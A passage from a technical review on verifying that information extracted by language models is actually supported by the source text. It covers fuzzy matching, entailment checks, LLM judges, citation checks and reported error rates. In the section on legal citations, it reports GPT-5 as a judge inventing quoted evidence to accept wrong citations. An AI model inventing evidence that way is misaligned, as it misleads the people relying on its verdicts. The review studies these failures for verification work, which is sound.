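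This method depends on the model listing items in the order of the text. If the text lists metoprolol first but the model returns "losartan", "25 mg", "metoprolol", "25 mg", the largest set consists of the two doses, so the method matches each drug's dose to the other drug's line. Overlaps cause a similar error. If the model returns both "metoprolol 25 mg" and "25 mg", the second item cannot share the first one's position, so the method matches it to losartan's dose. Google's sample prompt guards against both problems by asking for items in order of appearance and without overlaps, though a model may not comply.

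The Elixir port tries to place all items exactly before it considers partial or fuzzy matches. *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026* (2026) handles a harder case, in which a model rewrites a whole document with tags and the copy differs from the original. The software first pairs unique words and uses them as anchors. It then repeats this step between each two anchors, using words that are unique within that stretch. Finally, it extends the matches in both directions and uses fuzzy matching only for what remains. A second "25 mg", for example, is easy to place if the software has already paired the drug names on either side of it.

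### False matches in long documents

The longer the document, the more passages there are that could resemble the returned text by chance. If each unrelated passage has a probability q of passing the threshold, and the passages are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N passages is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If each possible starting position has a 0.0001 chance of producing a false match, the chance of at least one false match is about 5% in a note with 500 positions and 63% in a report with 10,000. These figures treat positions as independent, which is not strictly true because text repeats within documents, but longer documents still carry a higher risk. Short strings such as "25" are the most likely to produce false matches.

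Searching only the part of the document that the model was given reduces the risk of matching the wrong passage. If the model extracted a dose from the seventh chunk, a similar dose in the second chunk is not evidence for it.

*TimeStampEval* (2025) narrows the search differently. Its task is to find when someone spoke a given quotation in a long transcript. One fuzzy search compares the quotation with single sentences, and another aligns it with the whole text joined into one string. In informal testing, each search failed in some cases when used alone. The software maps character positions in the joined string back to sentences, adds neighbouring sentences and merges overlapping results. A language model then picks the right place from these short extracts. The model is most useful when several passages are nearly identical, because it can consider their meaning. It also corrects results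 that are one sentence off.

### Quotations with omissions

If a model leaves out words in the middle of a quotation, an exact search for the quotation fails, even if every remaining word is right. Sometimes the model marks the gap with an ellipsis, and software can split the quotation there and search for each fragment separately. If the gap is unmarked, the software also has to work out where to split the quotation. The Hugging Face code finds the longest run of words that the quotation shares with the document, sets it aside and repeats the search with the remaining words.

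LangExtract's port treats a quotation like "Started metoprolol for AFib" as a partial match. It would highlight only "Started metoprolol" and leave out the reason for the prescription.

A quotation can be inaccurate even when every fragment appears in the source. "Started metoprolol 25 mg b.i.d. for … stroke" joins two exact fragments of the invented note in their original order, but it gives the wrong reason for the drug. Requiring all fragments to come from the same sentence would reject this quotation. A developer can also reject fragments of one or two words and show the reader the source passage without omissions.

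### Repair, retry or reject

Once the software has found a passage, it can replace the returned text with the source's wording. This corrects "metoprolol 75 mg" to "metoprolol 25 mg" in the quotation. It also undoes unwanted corrections by the model. If the doctor had typed "metoprlol 52 mg" and the model returned "metoprolol 25 mg", the similarity would be 0.81, and the replacement would restore the suspicious "52 mg" for the pharmacist to see. But it wouldn't change a separate dose field that the model had filled with 75 or 25. The software should compare that field with the restored text, or a genuine quotation may appear beside a wrong value. It should also keep the model's original answer.

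When no passage is similar enough, a second model can try to restore the source's wording. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked four models to quote the mistakes in answers written by GPT-4o-mini, mainly to mathematics problems. The quotations often differed slightly from the answers, typically in the formatting of formulas or in paragraph breaks. The team gave o4-mini the quotations that failed to match, along with the original answer, and asked it to restore the exact text. A program then searched the answer for each restored quotation and sent any it couldn't find back to o4-mini, for up to three rounds in all.

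| Model that quoted | Exact matches at first | Exact matches after up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7% | 99.5% |
| o4-mini | 83.2% | 98.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 44.2% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 26.6% | 96.4% |

The percentages are shares of the passages that each model quoted. Restoration nearly removed the differences between models, but some of the repairs probably didn't need a language model, because a search that ignores spacing and line breaks would have found the same text. Mathematical answers are also shorter than many source documents and contain more formulas.

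The program accepted a restored quotation if it occurred anywhere in the answer, without checking that it corresponded to the first model's quotation. This is a serious gap for ordinary extraction, because a model asked to find the source wording for an invented "warfarin" might return "metoprolol", which would pass the search. A safer request would let the model reply that the source contains no such text. The software could also require the restored wording to meet the rules for numbers, negations and names.

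Rejecting all unmatched text is simpler, but it discards correct answers along with invented ones. In the running example, the model returned seven items, five of them correct by a reader's judgement. Keeping only exact matches would remove the invented warfarin, but also the correct "2025-10-03" and "twice daily". Precision would rise only from 0.71 to 0.75, because the misassigned stroke would remain, while recall would fall from 0.83 to 0.50. In the table from Min and colleagues, the same rule would have discarded almost three-quarters of the passages quoted by DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B.

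The loss is smaller if the model returns two fields for each item, the source's wording and the normalised value, and the software searches only for the wording. Rejected items are also worth keeping in a separate list, because the matcher may have rejected them wrongly. The Elixir port once failed to find 49 names in its benchmark, partly because it did not separate a name from a possessive ending, as in "Tooke's". LangExtract's *Changelog* records that after the developers changed how the software splits text into words, the number of missing names fell to zero and the number that needed fuzzy matching fell from 44 to 3.

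## How can a system check that a real passage supports the extracted value?

In the running example, source matching accepts "stroke" as the patient's condition because the word is in the note, but it was the patient's mother who had the stroke. To reject this answer, a system has to check support, meaning whether the passage establishes the value. The mother's stroke supports an entry under family history but doesn't show whether the patient has had one.

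Medical records often mention conditions that the patient doesn't have. Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Negation Detection*, tested software on a standard collection of hospital records with 12,592 labelled mentions of medical conditions. The patient plainly has the condition in 8,622 of them. In the other 32%, the condition is absent (2,594), possible (652), hypothetical (445), dependent on circumstances (148) or someone else's (131). An example of the last group is "Mother suffer MI in her 50's", where MI means a heart attack.

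On conditions that belonged to someone other than the patient, GPT-4o scored 0.805 out of 1, compared with 0.943 for a small Llama model trained on medical records. The researchers work for John Snow Labs, which offers trained models for this task. They also replaced medical terms in the records before sending them to GPT-4o, which may have lowered its score.

People and software that prepare reference answers make the same mistake. Stinard (2026), in *ClinicalBench*, found that the reference answers to 8 of 400 questions attributed a disease from the family-history section to the patient. A model that repeated the error would have scored a point.

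### Entailment models and judges

An entailment model compares two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis. It estimates how likely the premise is to entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or be neutral, meaning the hypothesis could be true or false. To check an extracted value, software uses the source passage as the premise and turns the value into a hypothesis.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Relation |
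|---|---|---|
| Mother had a stroke. | Family history: stroke | Entails |
| Mother had a stroke. | Patient's condition: stroke | Neutral |
| Started metoprolol 25 mg b.i.d. for AFib. | Drug: warfarin | Neutral |
| Started metoprolol 25 mg b.i.d. for AFib. | Metoprolol dose: 75 mg | Contradicts |

A support check should require entailment, because a system that rejects only contradictions would keep neutral errors such as the misassigned stroke and the invented warfarin. *JuryProbe* (2026) studied panels of language-model judges. Judges given the reference text accepted all 300 unaltered claims, but also 42 of 300 claims with false additions. The reference did not mention the additions, so it did not contradict them.

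A judge is a second language model that takes the passage and the value as input and outputs whether the passage supports the value, usually with a reason. It can check a new kind of field without training, but it costs more and takes longer than an entailment model, which is usually a small encoder.

*Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (Abbes, Prato and colleagues, 2025) compared encoders and large models on a related task, deciding whether a text contains enough information to answer a question. On Wikipedia passages, the best trained encoder was right 90.2% of the time and GPT-4o 95.5%. Their scores were 89.2% and 98.1% on news articles, and 75.9% and 76.1% on Covid-19 research. This task is easier than support checking in one respect, because there is no proposed answer to check.

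### How SafePassage works

Barrow and colleagues built the SafePassage pipeline for closed models that return only text. It has three steps:

1. **Generate:** The extraction model returns each value with a quotation as evidence. For a hearing date, it might quote "date(s) of hearing january 17, 2012".
2. **Align:** Smith–Waterman alignment finds the most similar stretch of the document. The software divides the number of matching characters by the length of the alignment and discards the item if the result is below 0.6.
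3. **Score:** An entailment model or a judge compares the value, written as "Hearing Date: 2012-01-17", with the stretch of the document found in step 2. The software removes or flags items with low scores.

The third step uses the document's wording, not the model's copy of it. If the note contains "metoprolol 25 mg" and the model misquotes it as "metoprolol 75 mg" to support a dose of 75 mg, the scorer receives the original text and should reject the dose.

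The alignment score ignores any part of the quotation outside the aligned stretch. With ordinary penalties for mismatches, an invented quotation such as "Started warfarin" could align with only the word "Started" in the note and still receive a perfect score. The scorer would then have to reject "Started" as evidence for warfarin.

Short quotations can also leave out context the scorer needs. SafePassage prompts the model to quote the value plus one or two neighbouring words. In the stroke example, the quotation could be "had a stroke", and no scorer could tell from those words that the stroke was the mother's. A developer can avoid this by giving the scorer more surrounding text. Kocaman and colleagues found that their Llama model did better with two sentences on each side of a condition than with the whole document.

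### How well SafePassage works

Barrow and colleagues had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta extract dates, places, organisations, judges and types of hearing from Canadian refugee decisions. The share of extracted items with a copying error in the quotation ranged from about 5% for o4-mini to 42% for Llama 4 Scout. In many of these errors, the model had corrected badly scanned text, for example by writing "October" for "o ctober". In another case, the model omitted the first of two hearing dates from its quotation.

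People judged 1,500 of the models' predictions on the first 1,000 documents in the collection. The table shows how well different scorers found the unsupported ones, counting each flag on an unsupported prediction as correct.

| Scorer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1, a ready-made hallucination detector | 0.800 | 0.235 | 0.364 |
| DeBERTaV3, a ready-made entailment model | 0.319 | 0.210 | 0.253 |
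| DeBERTaV3 trained on synthetic labels | 0.937 | 0.705 | 0.804 |
| DeBERTaV3 trained on 500 human labels | 0.950 | 0.724 | 0.822 |
| DeBERTaV3 trained on both | 0.928 | 0.857 | 0.891 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.878 | 0.782 | 0.827 |

The ready-made entailment model found only about one in five unsupported items, probably because a label and a value look little like the full sentences in its training data. Further training on synthetic and human labels made it better than the judge. The synthetic labels were about 40,000 of the judge's own verdicts, and the 500 human labels took two hours to produce. When the synthetic labels were also used, 200 human labels were enough for the model to outperform the judge.

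The small trained model also cost less than a ten-thousandth of a cent per item, compared with about $0.002 for GPT-4.1. However, the training and test items came from the same type of document and covered the same fields, so a team working with hospital notes would need its own labels and might get a different result.

The paper's summary states that SafePassage "reduces hallucinations by up to 85%". This figure is the best scorer's recall of 0.857, the share of unsupported items it flagged, not a comparison of finished tables with and without the pipeline. Some unsupported items have correct values. For example, one model returned "Canada" as a place but quoted "refugee protection division" as evidence. Removing that item would delete a correct value.

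For o4-mini, the evidence supported about 95% of items. With nine items per document, that leaves roughly one unsupported item in every two documents. If the scorer caught 86% of those, one would remain in about every 16 documents. The scorer's precision would probably be lower than in the table, because the test items came from all nine models, and false alarms make up a larger share of the flags when a model makes fewer errors.

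### The right case, the wrong page

Legal citations offer a harder test, because they often name both a case and the page that supports a claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) altered real citations from US court opinions and lawyers' briefs. Some changes swapped in an unrelated case, others swapped in a different case from the same document, and the hardest kept the right case but changed the page number. The judge received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page. It decided whether the citation supported the claim and explained why.

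Across 14 model configurations, judges caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The table gives percentages for five configurations on court opinions. The last two columns are for a stricter prompt.

| Judge | Unrelated case caught | Wrong page caught | Valid citations flagged | Wrong page caught, strict | Valid citations flagged, strict |
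|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 60.6 | 34.9 | 77.5 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5 | 99.6 | 55.5 | 11.6 | 68.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 99.8 | 59.8 | 13.1 | 73.2 | 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 51.5 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 56.3 | 11.0 | 67.7 | 13.7 |

GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages with the original prompt, but it also flagged a third of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely flagged a valid citation but missed almost two-thirds of the wrong pages.

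When GPT-5 missed a wrong-page error, its explanation claimed about two-thirds of the time that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that wasn't there. For example, one paragraph it checked quoted a ruling that statements "must be analyzed in context", but the page GPT-5 received was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation anyway and quoted a sentence about context that does not appear on the page. It may have remembered the sentence from elsewhere in the case or adapted it from the paragraph, but Verma did not test either explanation.

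Most of the paragraphs with a wrong page number quoted the case verbatim. In 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the cited page. A simple text search would have caught nearly all of these errors, though it would need to allow for changes that lawyers mark with brackets, such as "[I]t" for "it".

The stricter prompt told the judging models to look for any quoted words, to check the specific page, and not to claim that a page contained text they couldn't find. With this prompt, every model caught more wrong pages, by 10 to 28 percentage points in court opinions, but also flagged more valid citations. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more likely to flag citations in general, not better at telling wrong ones from valid ones.

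The true detection rates may be somewhat higher than those in the table, because some altered pages could still support the claim. Three legal analysts checked a small sample, and their judgements matched the intended labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs.

Search tools help with some of these errors. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) let GPT-5 search legal databases and the opinions it retrieved. It found 95.2% of quotations in which a word or two differed from the original and 83.2% of misrepresented rulings, but only 52.8% of wrong pages. One cause of the misses was missing data, since 19.9% of the opinions that the tested models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Missing data can't explain the misses in Verma's test, where the judge was given the page. Only 40.8% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained a real error.

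Judges do better on some other documents. *AtomCite* (2026), which checks page citations in multi-page documents, reports about 92% accuracy in deciding whether a page supports a claim. With each of three models, it corrected or removed at least 97% of 1,909 confirmed citation errors and kept 88% to 95% of 450 supported claims. However, only 51% to 59% of the replacement pages it proposed were correct. Legal opinions may be unusually difficult because neighbouring pages discuss the same dispute in the same vocabulary.

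### What to leave to code

These results suggest using ordinary code for every check that has an exact answer, and a judge or a trained entailment model for questions of meaning.

| Question | Best checked by | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Are the quoted words in the cited passage? | Code | "Started warfarin" is not in the note |
| Do the numbers, units and dates agree? | Code | 75 mg does not match "25 mg" |
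| Has a newer document replaced this one? | Code, if a reliable record exists | A later medication list replaces an earlier one |
| Whose condition is it? | Judge or entailment model | The stroke was the mother's |
| Is the condition present, absent or suspected? | Judge or entailment model | "Denies chest pain" does not mean chest pain |
| Does the passage establish the whole value? | Judge or entailment model | "Canada" needs more than "refugee protection division" |

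Code should first search for the passage in the source, then give the judge the text as it appears there. The judge then doesn't have to decide whether words are on a page, the task in which GPT-5 invented its evidence. If the judge quotes text as its reason, code can search for that quotation too.

Passing the code's verdict to the judge is riskier. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether judges notice that an answer cites an outdated internet standard. The judges saw the title, date and summary of both the old standard and its replacement. In some tests, they also saw a line from a record of which standards replaced which. With a correct record, they caught nearly every outdated citation, but a simple lookup would have done the same.

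The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 citations each judge caught.

| Judge | Without the record | With the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Warning the judges that the record was incomplete led all of them except Gemma to catch most of the errors they had stopped catching, but false alarms also returned. A judge told that code has found an exact match might also read less carefully, though Shah and colleagues did not test this. It seems safer to run the two checks separately and reject an item if it fails either one.

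### When an opinion becomes a fact

A value can also lack support even when all its names and numbers are right. For *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the proposed US ban on TikTok. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM (a Google tool that cites its sources) 10, 100 or 300 of these documents and asked each tool five questions.

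Of the 40 answers, 12 (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The counts were 4 of 10 for ChatGPT, 6 of 15 for Gemini and 2 of 15 for NotebookLM. (The paper swaps the first two counts, but its methods section lists only ten answers for ChatGPT.) One researcher did all the annotation, and the sample is too small to establish that NotebookLM is more accurate. The rates are also per prose answer, not per extracted item.

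The tools invented a few quotations, but mostly they overstated what the documents contained. For example, they presented a senator's opinion at a hearing about TikTok's dangers as fact. They also described documents as "written for a general audience" when nothing in the text supported that.

A keyword search would accept the senator's claim that TikTok is dangerous, and a lenient judge might too. An extraction system can make the check stricter by recording the speaker in a separate field. The hypothesis then becomes "The senator said that TikTok is dangerous", which the passage entails even though it does not entail "TikTok is dangerous".

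A yes-or-no verdict can also leave out how a claim differs from its source. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) therefore rates each cited claim on a five-level scale. The middle levels cover claims that appear in the source but have lost an important qualifier, changed direction or been placed in a misleading context. A developer of an extraction system could send such cases to a person instead of limiting the judge to accepting or rejecting them.

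### When the source is wrong

The checks described here cannot detect a false statement in the source document. If a doctor prescribed 50 mg of metoprolol but typed 25 mg in the note, an exact quotation would fully support a model's answer of 25 mg. Finding the error requires a second source, such as the pharmacy's record.

The same problem arises when the source document is a summary of other records. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an appendix of experimental results that an AI model compiled from a project's lab book and other derived documents. An earlier draft by a weaker model had contained invented identifiers and wrong counts. The project accepted the new version because it agreed with the lab book, but two separate extractions from the original data files later revealed errors in it too. A stronger judge comparing the appendix with the same lab book would not have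 found them.

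## How often do extracted entities and facts fail to match their documents?

Studies of entity and fact extraction report error rates from zero to about 70%, and much of this variation comes from differences in what they count as an error. Besides invented values, they may count wrong values, which misreport something in the document, and missed values, which the model leaves out. In studies that counted the three separately, invented values were usually the rarest and missed values were often the most common.

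### Names in short news sentences

Zhan and colleagues trained LLaMA3.1-8B to copy news sentences and put brackets around the names. None of the model's errors was a name from outside the text, and 38.2% were wrong labels. Its F1 on 3,453 test sentences was 93.85, where a name counted as correct only if both its text and its label were right. These figures imply that the model gave the wrong label to about 3 names in every 100.

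Some of those labels are defensible. In "Permian cash prices", the model labelled Permian as a location, but the reference labels it as miscellaneous because the dataset's guidelines put adjectives formed from names in that category. The model also labelled Super 12, a rugby competition that the reference leaves unlabelled.

Short, clean sentences give a model few chances to invent text. "Italy recalled Marcello Cuttitta." has four words to copy, no table to interpret and no scanning error to correct. Training also helps. The right answer for each of the 14,041 training sentences included an exact copy of the sentence, so the model was trained to copy as well as label. Models without this training copy less reliably. In Štulc and Drchal's tests, about a third of their unconstrained tagged outputs did not reproduce the input.

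Zhan and colleagues also gave eight models five worked examples in the prompt instead of training them. F1 was far lower. The breakdown of errors covers only trained models, so the zero result may not hold for a model given only a prompt.

Training on one kind of document can also lead a model to invent details when it extracts from another. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a regularly updated review, describes models trained on reports of randomised trials. When they were given other kinds of study, they invented details that a trial report would normally contain.

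### Facts from climate papers

A triple states a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, "CESM2 – has component – CAM6" links a climate model to the part that simulates its atmosphere. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract triples from PDFs of 2,000 papers. It returned 39,964, each with a passage from its source paper as evidence.

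Software checked the passages by fuzzy search against a text version of each paper, which a separate program, olmOCR 2, had produced from the PDF. The table gives the share of passages that did not match.

| Similarity required | All passages | Without evidence from tables and figures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.74% | 1.44% |
| 75% | 6.79% | 1.04% |
| 70% | 6.14% | 0.63% |

Acharya and colleagues call these hallucination rates, but the rates include every passage the software failed to find, whatever the reason. Loosening the threshold from 80% to 70% lowers the rate for all passages by only a fifth, while leaving out tables and figures lowers it by more than four-fifths at any of the three thresholds.

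One rejected triple stated that the Integrated Forecasting System, a weather model, has 137 levels. Its supporting passage resembled the paper's wording, but the search could not find it. According to Acharya and colleagues, such passages often come from tables and captions, which olmOCR and Gemini write out differently. The search will fail if Gemini turns a table row into a sentence and olmOCR keeps it as separate cells, even when both have read the row correctly. A figure may also contain no text to quote.

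Document parsing therefore probably explains much of the gap between 7.74% and 1.44%. Some of the gap may instead come from the model misreading tables more often than prose, which would produce the same pattern. Comparing a sample of the unmatched passages with the original pages could separate the two causes.

The prompt caused some mismatches by instructing Gemini to replace words such as "it" and "this model" with the full name. But a long passage with one wrong number easily passes a 70% threshold. The true share of invented evidence in running text could therefore be lower or higher than 0.63%.

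Acharya and colleagues also used the search to filter all 39,964 triples. It rejected 1,578, or 3.9%, which is below every rate for all passages in the table. A looser threshold or a different sample could explain the difference.

A fact can be true even if the passage returned with it doesn't match the document. In the full pipeline, the filter ran after a check for permitted types of relation and removed 1,014 triples. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a judge, accepted 835 of these (82%) as correct. But the judge saw only the triple and the returned passage, so it could have accepted an invented fact if an invented passage supported it.

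The 23,327 triples that survived every check have better evidence behind them, because the software had found a match in the paper for each passage. The judge accepted 98.96% of them. This figure is partly circular because the same model had also been the last filter, but human annotators accepted almost the same share, 625 of 631 surviving triples in a sample.

To estimate how much the pipeline missed, the researchers used 139 papers whose authors had used a public website to list the climate models, experiments and other items involved. Only about half of the listed items appeared in the papers' text. Of the 1,133 that did, the pipeline found 1,023, or 90.3%. It found 97% of the climate models but only 30 of 55 "activities", which are coordinated research campaigns. Scoring the pipeline against the full lists would have roughly halved its recall, even though no system could have copied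 items that were not in the text.

Checking the evidence passage avoids the false alarms that can occur when checking for the names in the triple. *Text2KGBench* (Mihindukulasooriya, Tiwari and colleagues, 2023) searched each source sentence for the triple's subject and object, after reducing words to their stems. When a model expanded "NATO" to "North Atlantic Treaty Organization", the search failed and the benchmark counted a hallucination. The researchers recognised this error and planned to allow for acronyms.

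### Fields in radiology and pathology reports

Clinical extraction usually means filling in a fixed form. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues used gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, to fill in such forms from German radiology reports. Five junior radiologists then corrected 920 of the forms field by field and flagged anything the report did not support.

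Unsupported content was flagged in 5 of 513 X-ray reports (1.0%) and 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5%). The forms had 24,638 fields in total, or about 27 per report. If each flagged report contained one invented field, about 0.04% of all fields would be invented.

Corrections of any kind were far more common. The radiologists edited 2,791 fields, or 11.3%, and left 7.6% of the X-ray forms and 25.6% of the CT forms unchanged. Many edits were probably small, because the average similarity in meaning between the original and corrected forms was at least 0.95 out of 1.

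A senior radiologist identified the main error in each of the 50 lowest-scoring reports of each type. Of these 100 reports, 63 had missing content, 29 had wrong or misplaced content, 4 had invented content and 4 were unclassified. Omissions also far outnumbered inventions in the discharge summaries that Schwethelm and colleagues studied.

The test probably makes the model look better than it is, for two reasons. The radiologists edited the model's output instead of filling in a blank form, which makes omissions easier to overlook. They also corrected only forms for which the model had chosen a suitable template, so the field figures exclude the effects of choosing the wrong template.

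In *One state, many questions*, Ge and Qiu (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-6-luna to extract eight fields, such as tumour grade, from 8,138 pathology reports. The model had to support each value with a quotation that matched the report character for character. In each batch, 1% to 2% of records had imperfect quotations. Barrow and colleagues found copying errors in 5% to 42% of items, but they tested older models on badly scanned legal text.

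Ge and Qiu also compared the values with a separate extraction by Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two models contradicted each other in 8 of 1,100 pairs of values, or 0.7%. This is encouraging, but the error rate could be higher, because both models could misread the same ambiguous sentence in the same way. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 across the fields. A kappa of 0.78 with so few contradictions could mean that one model returned values where the other found none, so missed values may be the larger problem.

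*Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data* (Grothey, Odenkirchen and colleagues, 2025) tested older models on 579 prostate cancer reports from 340 patients. GPT-4 gave the right answer for 98% of values across eleven fields in English and 97% in German. Llama 3 8B got 91% and 83% right.

A wrong value can look like an exact copy of the source text. In pathology, "pN1" means that cancer has reached the lymph nodes, while "Pn1" means that it has grown along nerves. Models sometimes returned "pN1" for reports that contained "Pn1" and gave no lymph node stage. A search that ignores letter case would find the returned text in the report and miss the error. GPT-4 invented no values in a separate test on ten reports that contained none of the eleven fields, but that test could not reveal this kind of confusion.

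### Trial data for systematic reviews

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question and often pools their results, so someone has to copy numbers from every paper into a table. In mid-2024, Oami, Okada and colleagues had three models do this for 36 studies on sepsis treatment (*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, 2026). Each run covered 504 background values, such as study design and patient characteristics, and 208 outcome values, such as deaths in each group.

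Two reviewers compared the answers with human-extracted data and classified each error. The table gives their counts for the first run with the standard prompt, and the percentages of all values in that category. It omits a few errors of other kinds.

| Data | Model | Missed | Wrong | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | ChatGPT-4o | 46 (9.1%) | 21 (4.2%) | 2 (0.4%) |
| Background | Claude 3 Sonnet | 15 (3.0%) | 17 (3.4%) | 1 (0.2%) |
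| Background | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13 (2.6%) | 26 (5.2%) | 11 (2.2%) |
| Outcomes | ChatGPT-4o | 62 (29.8%) | 11 (5.3%) | 2 (1.0%) |
| Outcomes | Claude 3 Sonnet | 26 (12.5%) | 1 (0.5%) | 2 (1.0%) |
| Outcomes | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 136 (65.4%) | 5 (2.4%) | 1 (0.5%) |

Invented values made up about 1% or less of the total, except in Gemini's background data. The share of missed values ranged from 2.6% to 65.4%. Gemini seems to have missed outcomes more because it stopped early than because it had trouble reading. When the researchers asked it to look for problems in its answer and improve it, the average share of outcomes without errors rose from 27.8% to 63.0%.

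A single run is also an unstable measure. Oami and colleagues repeated the whole extraction twice, weeks apart, and each model's outcome data agreed only 45% to 66% of the time across the three sessions. They used ordinary web interfaces and did not control the model version or settings, so changes to the service may explain some of the variation.

Whether an error was classed as "incorrect" or "fabricated" depends partly on how well the reviewers knew the paper. A number from the wrong patient group or date counted as incorrect, while false data that the reviewers considered a hallucination counted as fabricated. The reviewers might not have been able to trace a number that the model had miscopied or calculated from others in the paper.

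Newer models did well in a small test reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which used questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. Reviewers found no invented or distorted information in 75 answers from GPT-5 or in 75 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, made two errors, both misreadings rather than fabrications. The models generally omitted information more often than they invented or distorted it. With no errors in 75 answers, the true error rate could still be almost 4% at the usual 95% confidence level. These were also long written answers, so their error rates are hard to compare with those for single table cells.

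Using two models may reduce invented values further. The review *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* describes a study that combined GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The share of hallucinated values fell from about 2.5% to 0.25%, and accuracy was 94% where the models agreed. A person would still have to settle the values on which the models disagreed.

### Differences that come from the task

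Some fields are harder to extract than others, as shown most clearly by tests that use the same model and scoring throughout. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* describes a system that filled in research forms from cancer patients' notes. In the set used to develop the prompts, it got 98% of planned treatment start dates right but only 17% of the dates for a three-month follow-up assessment. Both fields hold dates, so the format cannot explain the gap. Follow-up dates may be harder because the model has to choose the right visit among several, while a note may state the planned start date once and plainly. The published figures don't test this explanation.

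*Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) compared three locally run models with expert extraction on 49 ultrasound reports, using a form with 185 fields. The best model, with 20 billion parameters, averaged 86.02% accuracy. It did very well at formatting dates and splitting up measurements, where people made mistakes in following the rules, but people did better with negation and clinical terms. The model would therefore score higher on a form made up mostly of dates and sizes than on one about which findings the doctor ruled out.

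Layout also matters, because a model must connect each number in a table with its row and column. Outcome data in systematic reviews often come from tables. The much higher share of missed outcomes in the tests by Oami and colleagues is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, because the outcome questions also varied between review topics.

### Differences that come from the measurement

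Part of the gap between background and outcome data in that study comes from the marking rule. A background answer counted as error-free if about 80% of its information was correct, while an outcome had to have the right numbers. Claude 3 Sonnet's averages of 92.4% for background data and 80.7% for outcomes are therefore not directly comparable.

The reference data can also be wrong. The system that filled in cancer research forms matched the hospital's database in 83.8% of cases in its final test and gave a different specific value in 8.6%. When the researchers checked the database, they found mismatches in about 7.5% of cases. Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore have corrected typing mistakes by hospital staff.

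Some studies use "hallucination" for any false statement. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports hallucination rates of 23% to 25% for four small models processing reports on the removal of blood clots from the brain. The wrong side of the body accounted for 44.74% of the hallucinations, and the wrong reopened vessel for another 30.70%. Oami and colleagues would probably have classed a left–right mix-up as incorrect data. Some of the vessels appeared nowhere in the report's findings, so the rates also include invented content. They cannot be compared with the 1.0% and 1.5% for radiology reports, which cover only unsupported content.

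When one score covers both invented and missing content, it can be impossible to tell how common each is. For *Predicting Pediatric Urological Surgery Duration Through Multimodal Patient-Physician Feature Fusion*, an engineer checked Qwen-3's output on 500 patient records. An answer with any false or invented content scored 0%, and an incomplete one received partial credit. The lowest average for any field was 93.43%. Invented details in 33 records would produce roughly that score, and so would a small omission in every record, but only the invented details would put false information in the table.

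Even precision and recall can have unusual meanings. Grothey and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a false positive if it was outside the permitted categories and as a false negative if it was one of them. If a model answered "pN1" when the report said "pN3", recall fell, even though the model had not left the value out. They also marked "pN0 (0/4)" as wrong when the expected answer was "pN0", although the addition only gives the number of affected lymph nodes.

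### The rates side by side

Most of these figures come from models that are no longer current. The only recent ones are for gpt-6-luna on pathology reports, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a comparison. Ge and Qiu also used the larger gpt-6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but only to answer questions about tissue slides. No comparable rates seem to exist for these two larger models on any task in the table below, or for Gemini models later than 2.5 Pro on triples and systematic reviews.

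*Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction*, published in October 2026, reports precision and recall for GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano on breast cancer reports, but does not directly measure how often the models invented text. For the protein HER2, GPT-4o mini had a precision of 56% to 60% without examples in the prompt. The errors could be invented results, misread results or correct results in the wrong form.

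A dash in the table means the researchers did not report that kind of error separately. The percentages for names are shares of all errors, so they are not comparable with the other rows.

| Task and source | Model | Denominator and rule | Invented or unmatched | Wrong | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news, Zhan and colleagues | LLaMA3.1-8B, trained | All errors; exact text and label | 0% | 86.3%, including 38.2% wrong labels | 13.7% |
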